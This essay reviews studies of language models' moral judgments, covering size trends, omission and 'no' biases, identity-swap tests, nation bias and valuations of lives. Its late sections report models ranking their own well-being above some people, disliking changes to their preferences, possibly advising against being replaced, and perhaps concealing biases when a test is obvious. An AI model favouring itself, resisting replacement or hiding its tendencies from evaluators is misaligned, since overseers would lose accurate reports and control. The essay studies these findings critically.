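The larger model in every pair endorses beneficence less, which brings it closer to people. But Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro (at 3.15) are below the human average. Larger models may be converging on that average or passing it toward a lower figure, and fifteen models are too few to tell which.

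Harm shows no such pattern. In the three pairs where both models have usable scores, the larger Mistral and OpenAI models are further from human judgments than the smaller ones, while the larger Claude model is closer.

The effect of model size also depends on the statements. Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 write new statements and kept 90 after three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them. Llama 3 8B scored 1.48 points higher on beneficence than Llama 3 70B on the original statements, but only 0.49 higher on the new ones. The gap between the two Mistral models shrank from 1.37 to 0.61. No human sample rated the new statements, so we don't know which models were closer to people on them.

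Small models may also be more inclined to agree with whatever they read, which would raise their scores because agreeing with any of the nine original statements counts as the more utilitarian answer. Reversing the scale corrects for a preference for high numbers but not for a tendency to agree. Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 scored higher than their larger counterparts on both beneficence and harm, as this explanation predicts. Claude 3 Haiku is an exception, since it endorsed beneficence more than Opus did but harm less.

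Even a genuine score of 6 on impartial beneficence wouldn't mean that a model judges impartially. One statement on that scale says that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them. Someone with no tie to the farmer or the mill owner can decide fairly between them and still disagree with that statement, because they think the farmer's sister may care more about her brother than about a stranger.

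### Small wrongs and American averages

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In surveys, American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the concerns more evenly.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used 116 one-sentence descriptions of people behaving badly or just oddly. In a loyalty case, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority case, a girl takes the car after her curfew, against her father's orders. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the descriptions for a study published in 2015. Kirgis gave them to 21 models from six companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 to models from the first half of 2025,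 such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and for most models he averaged ten answers.

The models ranked the kinds of wrong in roughly the same order as people did, but they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest gap was on loyalty. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, because they gave even less weight to loyalty and authority.

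Kirgis read these distances from a chart made with principal component analysis, which here reduces the ratings to the two dimensions that account for most of the variation. The chart makes the trend easy to see but doesn't measure it, and it leaves out any differences along other dimensions. He calls his findings preliminary, mainly because he had few questions and few answers from each model.

This trend arguably leads towards impartiality. Loyalty and obedience tie people to their own side, which Smith's spectator doesn't have. An onlooker who doesn't work for the company might well find the employee's joke harmless. But the severity ratings could also mean that the models have simply picked up the outlook of American liberals, who also give loyalty and authority less weight and are no more disinterested than anyone else.

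Models from the same company also gave similar ratings, as we would expect if each company's raters and written principles had shaped its models. Kirgis mentions this possibility, but says his study cannot show where in training the differences arise.

Marraffini and colleagues found that larger models' moral judgments were closer to people's, while Kirgis found that they were further away. Both results can hold, because the studies measured different attitudes, tested different models and used different human samples. A model can agree with the public about donating kidneys, for example, but disagree about disloyal jokes. Much of the change Marraffini and colleagues found was between models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and models several times larger, and none of the open models Kirgis tested was that small.

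Neither study compared base models with the assistants built from them. A company's larger models usually get more text and more elaborate post-training, so a difference between a small assistant and a large one could come from the text or the post-training.

### Whom a driverless car should spare

The trend is more regular in the Moral Machine experiment, which asks people whom a driverless car should spare when it can't save everyone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, with human preferences. The distance D from those preferences fell with the number of parameters S roughly as

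D ∝ S^(−0.10).

Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance between its moral judgments and people's by about 21 per cent (the distance is multiplied by 10^(−0.10)). Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained half of the variation between models, more than release date did.

This measure treats closeness to human preferences as success, whatever those preferences are. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* lists nine preferences in the experiment, including one about people of high and low social status. If the public would rather save a mill owner than a hired man, a model that agrees does better on this measure.

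### Altruism, inaction and the word "no"

We can sometimes tell that a model's moral judgment is wrong without knowing the right answer, because the judgment depends on something that shouldn't matter. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports two biases of this kind in tests of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2023 or 2024.

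In the first study, the models and 285 people from a representative American sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine of these, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and many of these set the overall benefit of an action against a moral rule.

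The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. They also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing over acting in the moral dilemmas.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* compares how often people and language models choose an altruistic option when it requires action and when it requires doing nothing. As an illustration, a mill owner might spare a farmer a flood, at some cost to himself, either by opening a shut sluice gate or by leaving an open one alone. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing.

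The models seem to lean towards both altruism and inaction. These leanings cancel when altruism requires action and add up when it doesn't. If each shifts their choices by about 25 percentage points, the models should choose the altruistic option about 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 100 per cent in the second, which is close to what they did. A preference for inaction alone would have pushed the first figure well below 50 per cent.

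The second study, with 474 people, also found that most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on the wording of the question. A model might answer "no" when asked whether the owner should open the gate, and "no" again when asked whether he should leave it shut. A third study, with 491 people, repeated the test on everyday quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, people's answers in that study differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

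A faithful average of human judgments would lean towards inaction about as much as people do, and hardly at all towards answering "no". An ideal judge might give some weight to the difference between causing harm and allowing it, but would be consistent enough to give the same verdict when someone rewords the question. The models' bias towards "no" therefore fits neither an average nor an ideal. Their greater altruism, however, could bring them closer to an ideal judge, since the average person might be too selfish.

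### Whether the biases come from post-training

In the fourth study of their published paper, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and concluded that both biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

Dolan describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". The base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither bias.

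Centaur, which had further training on what people do in experiments, also lacked the biases, so becoming good at such tasks doesn't seem to create them. This makes the result more convincing, because a base model might appear unbiased only because it doesn't follow the question well and answers almost at random. The base model also had no clear leaning, which makes it less likely that the models exaggerated a slight human leaning by favouring the most common answer. But all three versions belong to one family, and other companies' models may have acquired their biases differently.

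Post-training may have failed to remove the bias towards "no" partly because a cautious "no" can look sensible on its own, and a rater who never sees the reversed question can't notice that the model also said "no" to that. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such problems, and that developers should test for inconsistency directly.

A study of other biases seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and model answers, training each combination three times with different random settings. They then measured 32 biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only the fine-tuning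 data, so the researchers concluded that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

The two conclusions are compatible. Itzhak and colleagues asked what makes fine-tuned models differ from one another, while Cheung and colleagues asked what changes when a base model becomes a chatbot. If every collection of chatbot data made models more likely to answer "no", all four combinations would shift together, and swapping the collections would not reveal the shift. Some of Itzhak and colleagues' figures also show biases that appeared only after fine-tuning. One score measures how often a model accepts or rejects an argument because of how believable its conclusion is, with 0 meaning no bias. On invalid arguments, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after fine-tuning, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39.

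Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked inside the networks instead. They compared seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The base models already represented care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as distinct directions in their internal activity, in a pattern resembling how people sort moral concerns. Post-training altered parts of that pattern. So a model can learn from text alone what loyalty is, but the weight it gives loyalty in its verdicts may depend on later training. That would fit what Kirgis found, though it doesn't show that post-training caused Kirgis's result.

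### Newer models

All the models that Marraffini, Kirgis and Cheung tested are at least a year old. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) examined the yes-no bias in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. He ran them in 23 configurations, with various amounts of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas.

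Suppose a model says "yes" 20 per cent of the time when asked whether it approves of opening the gate, and 10 per cent of the time when asked whether it opposes opening it. If we count "no, I don't oppose it" as support, the model supports opening the gate 20 per cent of the time under the first wording and 90 per cent under the second. The average, 55 per cent, is a fair estimate of its view. The difference, 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70, measures its bias toward answering "yes" or "no". A model that always said "no" would score −1.

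The model may get this score because it favours the word "no", the option listed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by reordering the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the words "yes" and "no" and −0.21 from their order. With neutral labels, it had no clear preference for accepting or rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the ordinary yes-no test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards accepting what the question proposed, by 0.42. In the ordinary test, an opposite bias from the words "yes" and "no" presumably offset this.

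Every configuration had at least one such bias, and neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which biases it had or how large they were. Reasoning changed the biases without reliably removing them, although Claude Opus 5 had only small ones when it reasoned as much as possible. The results show the effect of rewording a question, but they don't show whether the newer models still favour inaction.

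Other researchers had found similar problems in older models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the tendency to agree that is common among survey respondents, but found that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' morals don't hold up. Their finding is a reason for caution about small differences between models in any study that used only one format.

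Larger and newer models seem more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) estimated how likely models were to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. Early models such as Llama 2 7B often gave probabilities between 25 and 75 per cent, while newer and larger ones, up to GPT-5.1, usually gave probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. Most models leaned towards keeping the rule. The paper suggests that post-training probably causes this decisiveness, because raters mark down noncommittal answers.

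Decisiveness can hide a bias. Huang describes the probability that a model supports a course of action as

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is how strongly the model favours the action, m is the push from the wording and s is small when the model is decisive. The wording adds m in one version of the question and subtracts it in the other.

Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.05. In an easy case with θ = 0.5, the model supports the action almost 100 per cent of the time under one wording and 98 per cent under the other, so it looks consistent. In a close case with θ = 0.1, the same change in wording reduces its support from almost 100 per cent to 2 per cent. A less decisive model with s = 0.5 would show the effect even in the easy case, with 83 per cent support under one wording and 60 per cent under the other. Someone who tested the decisive model only on easy cases would conclude that wording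 doesn't affect it.

The models' judgments were fairly stable when Huang asked for free-form answers instead of a "yes" or "no". A separate model classified the decisions in these answers, and the results agreed well with the original models' numerical ratings of the same options, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from turning a judgment into a one-word answer. This is reassuring about the underlying judgments, but users who ask yes-no questions and follow the advice are still exposed to the bias.

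Models also seem to portray people as kinder than they are. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 answered a 12-item survey about a scenario while playing many different people. Their answers understated malice and overstated virtue. This is a failure of averaging, since a faithful mixture of viewpoints would include ill will as often as it occurs. The bias might be harmless when a model gives its own verdict, but it would mislead someone who asked how villagers would treat a travelling family.

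### More languages and more cultures

A larger corpus isn't necessarily more diverse, so the better test is to compare models trained on text from different ranges of languages and cultures.

Studies of existing models disagree on whether scale and diverse training data improve how models represent cultural differences. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) tested multilingual models in several languages and found that their moral judgments varied considerably with the language. It concluded that larger models with more diverse training data represent cultural differences better, though still poorly for languages with little text. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys of moral attitudes and found no convincing evidence that multilingual models reflected cultural differences better than monolingual models, or that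 larger models did better than smaller ones.

The models in the survey comparison understated the differences between cultures, treating most topics as matters of international agreement. A model that gives every country the same middling rating hides their disagreement, just as a rating of 4 hid the disagreement in the village divided over the common. The models also rated most topics as more acceptable than people in the surveys did, so averaging the surveyed countries doesn't fully explain their answers. The paper describes the models' outlook as rather liberal, like that of rich Western societies. Kirgis found something similar with American vignettes.

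Neither comparison isolates the effect of diversity. Models from different developers also differ in size, quality of training text and post-training. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* points to differences between OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Mistral NeMo, but many things besides the variety of their sources could explain them.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined answers to moral questions in six languages from OLMo-2-32B, a model whose developers have published its training data, and searched that data for passages with the same wording. Most matches came from ordinary web pages used in basic training, but for answers in languages other than English, a larger share came from the smaller, more carefully chosen sets of text used later in training. A few selections by the developers may therefore influence the model's moral answers more in those languages than in English. Matching words don't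 prove that a passage caused an answer, though, because the model might have reached the same verdict without it.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the diversity of the training text and measured the effect on a model's moral judgments. Such an experiment would need at least two models with the same design and the same amount of training text, one trained on a narrow range of languages or cultures and the other on a wide range. Researchers would test both base models, then test them again after identical post-training to see whether any difference remains. Itzhak and colleagues considered training one model on different corpora to find the source of cognitive biases, but rejected the idea as "costly and unrealistic".

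A small version might be feasible if someone adapted the simulated sources of Abreu and colleagues, replacing their invented facts with the moral verdicts of invented villagers. One corpus would contain only letters from the farmer's friends, a second would add the mill owner's friends, and a third would also add the hired man and somebody who had seen the gate. All three would have the same number of words. If opposite loyalties cancel, adding the owner's friends should remove the slant towards the farmer but leave the false belief about the flood. Adding the witness would test whether a model can use one person's knowledge to correct a belief that everyone else shares. A model as small as GPT-2 might not reason well enough to do this, so if it failed, we could conclude little about larger models.

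## Whether verdicts change when identities are swapped

An identity-swap test can show that a model is partial without comparing its answers with people's. The tester changes whom a decision affects, or who makes it, keeps the other facts the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. If a model's verdict is that Tom the mill owner owes Will the farmer 100, the amount should still be 100 when Will owns the mill and Tom is the farmer. If the second verdict is 70, at least one of the two is wrong, whatever the right figure is.

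### Four explanations for an impartial tone

Neuman, who suggested that models might reach a "view from everywhere", describes four ways a model could come to sound fair. It may reason much as Rawls wanted, ignoring identity, protecting basic liberties and looking after the worst off. Its answers may be a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text. Its answers may instead repeat a dominant discourse, the outlook of the universities, courts, newspapers and professions that produce so much English text. Or post-training may have rewarded universal-sounding language about safety, fairness and inclusion.

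Any of these could lead a model to say that the village should make up the hired man's lost wages. Neuman therefore wants to see how a model's choices change under different conditions. In the simplest comparison, the tester first gives the model no identity, then tells it that it is rich or poor, or an employer or a worker. Finally, the tester puts it behind a veil by telling it that it will occupy some position in the society without saying which one.

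The odds behind the veil matter too. Suppose a village has 90 Orins and 10 Taves (two of Neuman's invented groups), and a new weir would gain each Orin 1 and cost each Tave 5. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred villagers expects to gain

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

and so builds the weir. Someone with an equal chance of being an Orin or a Tave expects to lose 2 and doesn't. Neuman asks for one version with an equal chance of becoming each person and another with chances weighted by population. Read literally, these are the same, because giving each person an equal chance already gives the larger group more weight. The more useful contrast is between equal chances for people and equal chances for groups.

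A follower of Rawls would ignore the odds and ask who is worst off. He would reject the weir if the Taves are poor, but accept it if they are so rich that they would still be better off than the Orins after paying for it. A model that had merely learned to object whenever a minority loses would reject the weir in both cases.

Neuman invents groups because familiar labels such as "Christian" or "rich" may prompt a stock political response. A tester can describe the invented Orins, Belans and Taves purely by their size, income, health and exposure to risk, and then attach the same descriptions to real groups. If the verdict changes, the labels must have changed it. He also proposes scenarios that reverse history, in which a formerly dominant group is now the poorest and a historically marginalized group controls most of the resources. Running the tests on base models and their post-trained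 versions could show when in training a tendency appears.

| Test | Real abstraction | Corpus averaging | Dominant discourse | Language rewarded in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned identity | Same verdict for every identity | Verdict moves towards what such people usually write | Verdict moves towards how educated outsiders describe such people | Same fair-sounding language, though the verdict may move |
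| Veil | Verdict depends on the stakes and on who is worst off | Little change from the answer without a veil | Textbook arguments about the veil | More talk of fairness, whatever the stakes |
| Invented groups | Same verdict as for real groups in the same position | Verdict changes because the groups have no reputation | Verdict changes because no familiar script applies | Same inclusive compromise |
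| Formerly dominant group now worst off | Helps the group that is now worst off | Follows the commonest attitude to each group | Keeps siding with the historically marginalized group | Sides with the group that post-training treated as vulnerable, or with both |
| Base and post-trained versions | Could appear at either stage | Appears in the base model, with varied answers | Appears in the base model and may grow stronger | Appears or grows much stronger after post-training |

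Neuman states what real abstraction would predict and how to interpret the comparison between stages of training. Most of the other entries are inferences from his descriptions, and a model could easily combine several of these mechanisms. In his abstract, Neuman promises data on people, base models and post-trained models, but his draft describes the tests without reporting any results. The available evidence comes from narrower tests by other researchers.

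### Choosing whom to rescue

In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) made nine models choose one person from a short list in each of four dilemmas. In two, the model chose whom to help, either with a lift on a snowy night or by pulling them out of the sea. In the other two, it had to choose whom to throw out of an overloaded hot-air balloon or whom to hit with a car whose brakes had failed. Four models were closed (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) and five were openly available (Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B).

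The people on the list differed only in age, gender, dress, colour, race, looks or disability, or in two of these at once, which gives seven single attributes and 21 pairs. For each attribute or pair, each model answered ten questions in each of five rounds for all four dilemmas. This produced 5,600 answers per model and 50,400 in total.

All nine models favoured some identities over others, whereas an impartial judge would choose at random or decline to choose. Overall, they tended to favour people described in the prompt as modestly dressed, Black, good-looking or disabled, and to pass over those described as luxuriously dressed, "yellow", unpleasant-looking or non-disabled. Xu and colleagues present the selection rates mainly as heat maps and discuss few effect sizes, so it is hard to say how strong these preferences were.

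High rates would not necessarily mean strong preferences. When nothing else distinguishes three people in the water, even a very weak preference can decide most of the answers. Its effect might disappear if one of the three were a little closer to drowning. The test shows that looks can affect the choice, but it doesn't measure how much danger the model would let a plainer person face to help a handsome one.

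Some preferences also depended on the dilemma. In the balloon dilemma, the models mostly chose to throw out the 70-year-old and the luxuriously dressed person. In the failing-brakes dilemma, they mostly chose to hit the eight-year-old and the modestly dressed person. No obvious view of what people are worth would produce both results. Perhaps some models named the person to spare instead of the person to sacrifice. Xu and colleagues used a single wording for each dilemma, so they couldn't separate a preference about people from a reaction to the wording.

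They report that the openly available models favoured African, Black, disabled and androgynous people more than the closed models did. This comparison is shaky because it involves only five models against four, and because the formula for the preference score and the caption of its chart give opposite meanings to a positive score.

Not every preference on their list is a bias. A disabled person may be in more danger in the sea, and an eight-year-old has more years to lose than a 70-year-old. Good looks are the clearest example of an attribute that should make no difference.

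### Votes at the United Nations

Countries behave differently, so a model that treats them all alike may simply lack information about them. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of bias. A model can be biased because it misrepresents the world as it is, or because it departs from an ideal of equal treatment for everyone. The paper uses the first meaning for countries and takes its baselines from 722 UN Security Council records.

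They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 22B and Qwen3 30B (with reasoning switched off) on the five permanent members. In the simplest of their five tests, a model voted as a country's representative on 66 draft resolutions that the Council had failed to adopt. It scored +1 if it voted in favour when the country had voted against, −1 for the reverse, and half a point when an abstention was involved. A total of zero means the errors balanced.

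| Country | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |

Every model made the three Western countries look more supportive than they actually were. Only GPT-4o mini made China and Russia look much more hostile. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards the Western members and against China and Russia.

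Part of the Western advantage may come from a general tendency to predict "yes". When the researchers repeated the test with ten elected members, including Japan and Gabon, nearly all the scores were positive. The four models overestimated the elected members' support by 0.09 to 0.19 points per draft, compared with 0.25 to 0.31 for the three Western powers. Because the elected members had seldom voted against anything, there was less room to overestimate their support, so this tendency could explain more of the Western advantage than these figures suggest.

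The weakest test produced the most dramatic results. Choi and colleagues took resolutions that the Council had adopted, told each model that one of the five permanent members had vetoed them, and asked which member was most likely to have done so. Mistral Small named Russia about 89 per cent of the time, Llama 68 per cent and Qwen3 54 per cent. GPT-4o mini named the United States 60 per cent of the time and Russia 37 per cent. Since the models were told there had been a veto and had to name a country, a sensible guess would be one that often votes against drafts. The researchers count every answer as bias against the country named, because nobody had vetoed anything. But Russia comes last for five of the Council's eight functions on their own measure of voting behaviour, so many of these answers may be reasonable guesses.

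In another test, the models had to choose which of two countries was more "uncooperative". On six of the eight functions, all four chose China more often than its voting record seemed to justify. That baseline counts votes on failed drafts, gives a country less credit for supporting its own proposals, and uses a language model to sort the drafts by subject. These choices are debatable, and a different measure could rate China as uncooperative.

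An identity swap would attach one voting record to different countries and check whether the model's description changed. In the benchmark's closest test, the researchers had each model write neutral headlines about the failed drafts, then measured whether these were closer in meaning to headlines supporting a country or to ones opposing it. All four models leaned slightly towards France and slightly against Russia, but the average scores for all countries were within about 0.04 of zero. The test also didn't control for differences in the countries' conduct.

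### The price of a life

The most widely discussed result of this kind concerns how many people of one nationality a model would trade for one of another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, repeating each question 20 times, ten in each order. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. In their general set of 500 outcomes, the utilities predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for a program that answered at random, so the preferences were not just noise.

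To compare lives, they varied the number of people N from each country X and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a and b can differ between countries. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o, they report, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese below Pakistani ones. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny having any such preference when someone asks it directly.

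The curve can make a modest preference look very large. If a is the same for two countries and their values of b differ by d, one life in the favoured country is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other. With d = 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 when a = 1 and about 10 to 1 when a = 0.2. A small a means that the model's choices hardly respond to the number of people who will live. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak one combined with a small a.

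Critics have also objected that each option mentioned only the people saved from a terminal illness, and didn't say that choosing it would leave the others to die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome or surprising one. When a critic reran the test so that each option also stated who would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7, but the ranking of Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed the same. The tests therefore give some evidence of a consistent preference, but the published ratios are a poor guide to its size, and none of the tests shows what a model would do if lives depended on it.

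The researchers replied that they had meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implied. That makes the original result harder to attribute to the identity swap alone. News that a person in a poor country has survived a serious illness may also be evidence about the hospitals there, so changing the nationality changes other facts.

They added that the rates come much closer to one to one when a model reasons before answering. This is encouraging, since an important decision would probably involve some reasoning, but reasoning doesn't make models more even-handed in general. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for their opinions on 20 subjects, including immigration and free speech, and scored how far the answers were from neutral, from 0 to 1. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.64 and lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.79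 to 0.69. A firm opinion isn't necessarily a partial one, since an ideal judge might have firm opinions about immigration. Still, these results are a reason to run the swap test both with and without reasoning.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences were more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, agreement between models about the value of different lives would be weak evidence that they are right, because the models would not have reached their views independently.

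Their proposed remedy is a form of averaging. They simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from the US census and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority votes rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political views moved away from the cluster of views most models hold. An assembly of Americans wouldn't necessarily value a foreigner's life as highly as an American's, so a model fine-tuned this way could still value lives unequally, though at different rates.

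### A stake of its own

The hope that a model could be disinterested rests partly on the assumption that it has nothing to gain. A model that favoured AI systems would be an interested party in any dispute between them and people. When Mazeika and colleagues compared years of healthy life for various individuals, GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and that of other AI agents above that of some people.

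The evidence that GPT-4o favours itself is weak, because the option was worded as a benefit to "you". In a smaller test, GPT-4o mini valued a benefit to "you" much more than the same benefit with a note that "you" meant an AI assistant, and it valued a benefit to an AI assistant described in the third person even less. In the text models learn from, "you" almost always means a human, so a choice that looks selfish may partly favour an unnamed person.

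Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially when the reversal was large. This could reflect a wish to preserve themselves, but it could also follow from the preferences. Anyone who thinks torture is wrong has a reason other than self-interest to dislike a future in which they approve of it.

Neuman separates three things that might be called a model's self-interest. A model can write as though it wanted to survive, it can protect its own operation because that helps with a task it was given, or it can experience its existence as valuable. Behavioural tests can investigate the first two but can't establish the third. The second is enough to bias a model acting as a judge. If the village hires an AI agent to run the mill's accounts and tells it to keep them running no matter what, the agent has a reason to advise against being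 replaced, even if it feels nothing.

Neuman suggests that a veil of ignorance for such systems would have to hide whether the chooser will be a human or an AI. A simpler test would show a model three versions of the same record of bookkeeping errors and ask each time whether the village should replace the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper would be the model itself in one version, a rival company's model in another and a person in the third. Greater leniency towards itself than towards its rival would suggest self-interest. Greater leniency towards both AI systems than towards the person would suggest a broader loyalty, provided that the errors cost the same to correct in every case.

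A preference for text written by AI would be harder to interpret. A model might choose an AI-written letter over a villager's because it is clearer or its phrasing is more familiar, without giving any weight to the author's interests. A tester could check this by keeping the letter the same and changing only who is said to have written it.

### What passing would prove

A model can pass an identity-swap test because it recognizes that it is being tested. In Xu and colleagues' dilemmas, models declined to choose most often when the people differed in gender, colour or race, and less often when they differed in age, dress or looks. The preference for good-looking people was also clearer when the prompt combined looks with another attribute. Xu and colleagues suggest that models can conceal their tendencies when the choice is simple. Another explanation, which doesn't assume concealment, is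 that post-training teaches models to recognize obvious questions about discrimination, but this training generalizes only partly to less obvious ones.

Testers can make the test harder to recognize by asking about Tom and Will in separate conversations and placing the names among ordinary details. Invented groups also make it harder to recognize, though perhaps not for long, because Neuman's draft is public and a future model may have been trained on text about the Orins.

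Changing the verdict is sometimes correct. If a seven-year-old had left the sluice gate shut, the village should not treat him like the mill owner. Neuman similarly points out that treating groups differently can be discrimination in one case and a necessary accommodation in another. Even a bare label can be evidence. When a model is told only that one man owns a mill and another works for wages, it can reasonably guess that a debt of 100 would hurt the wage worker more. Stating both men's incomes removes that reason for treating them differently, so any remaining difference in the verdicts is more suspicious. Stating everything that a person's position involves is harder, which was part of Young's objection to impartiality.

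Assigned identities raise a different problem. A model told to answer as the mill owner may answer 20 simply because it is following the instruction well. Neuman adds that a model may copy a group's vocabulary, or match its average opinions in surveys, without reproducing how its members weigh one thing against another. He therefore wants to give the same dilemmas to real people, including people with conflicting loyalties, such as poor conservatives. To test partiality, the tester would have to tell the model that it owns the mill and also ask it to judge fairly.

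A developer could also make a model pass the test by averaging its answers. Suppose the model gives 100 when Will is the farmer and 70 when Tom is. If software always runs both versions and reports the mean, the answer is 85 whichever man is the farmer. This removes the favouritism between Tom and Will but adds no information about the flood.

For the same reason, an identity-swap test can't detect an error that applies equally to everyone. A model that has learned the village's belief that the flood was unavoidable may output 60 whether the farmer is Tom, Will or an Orin. An Athenian who tolerated the abandonment of newborns might have tolerated it in every family. To find errors like these, a tester has to keep the names and change a fact that ought to matter. If the model still outputs 60 when the prompt includes the fact that the owner left the gate shut, it has failed to use relevant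 information, even though it passed the test of disinterest.
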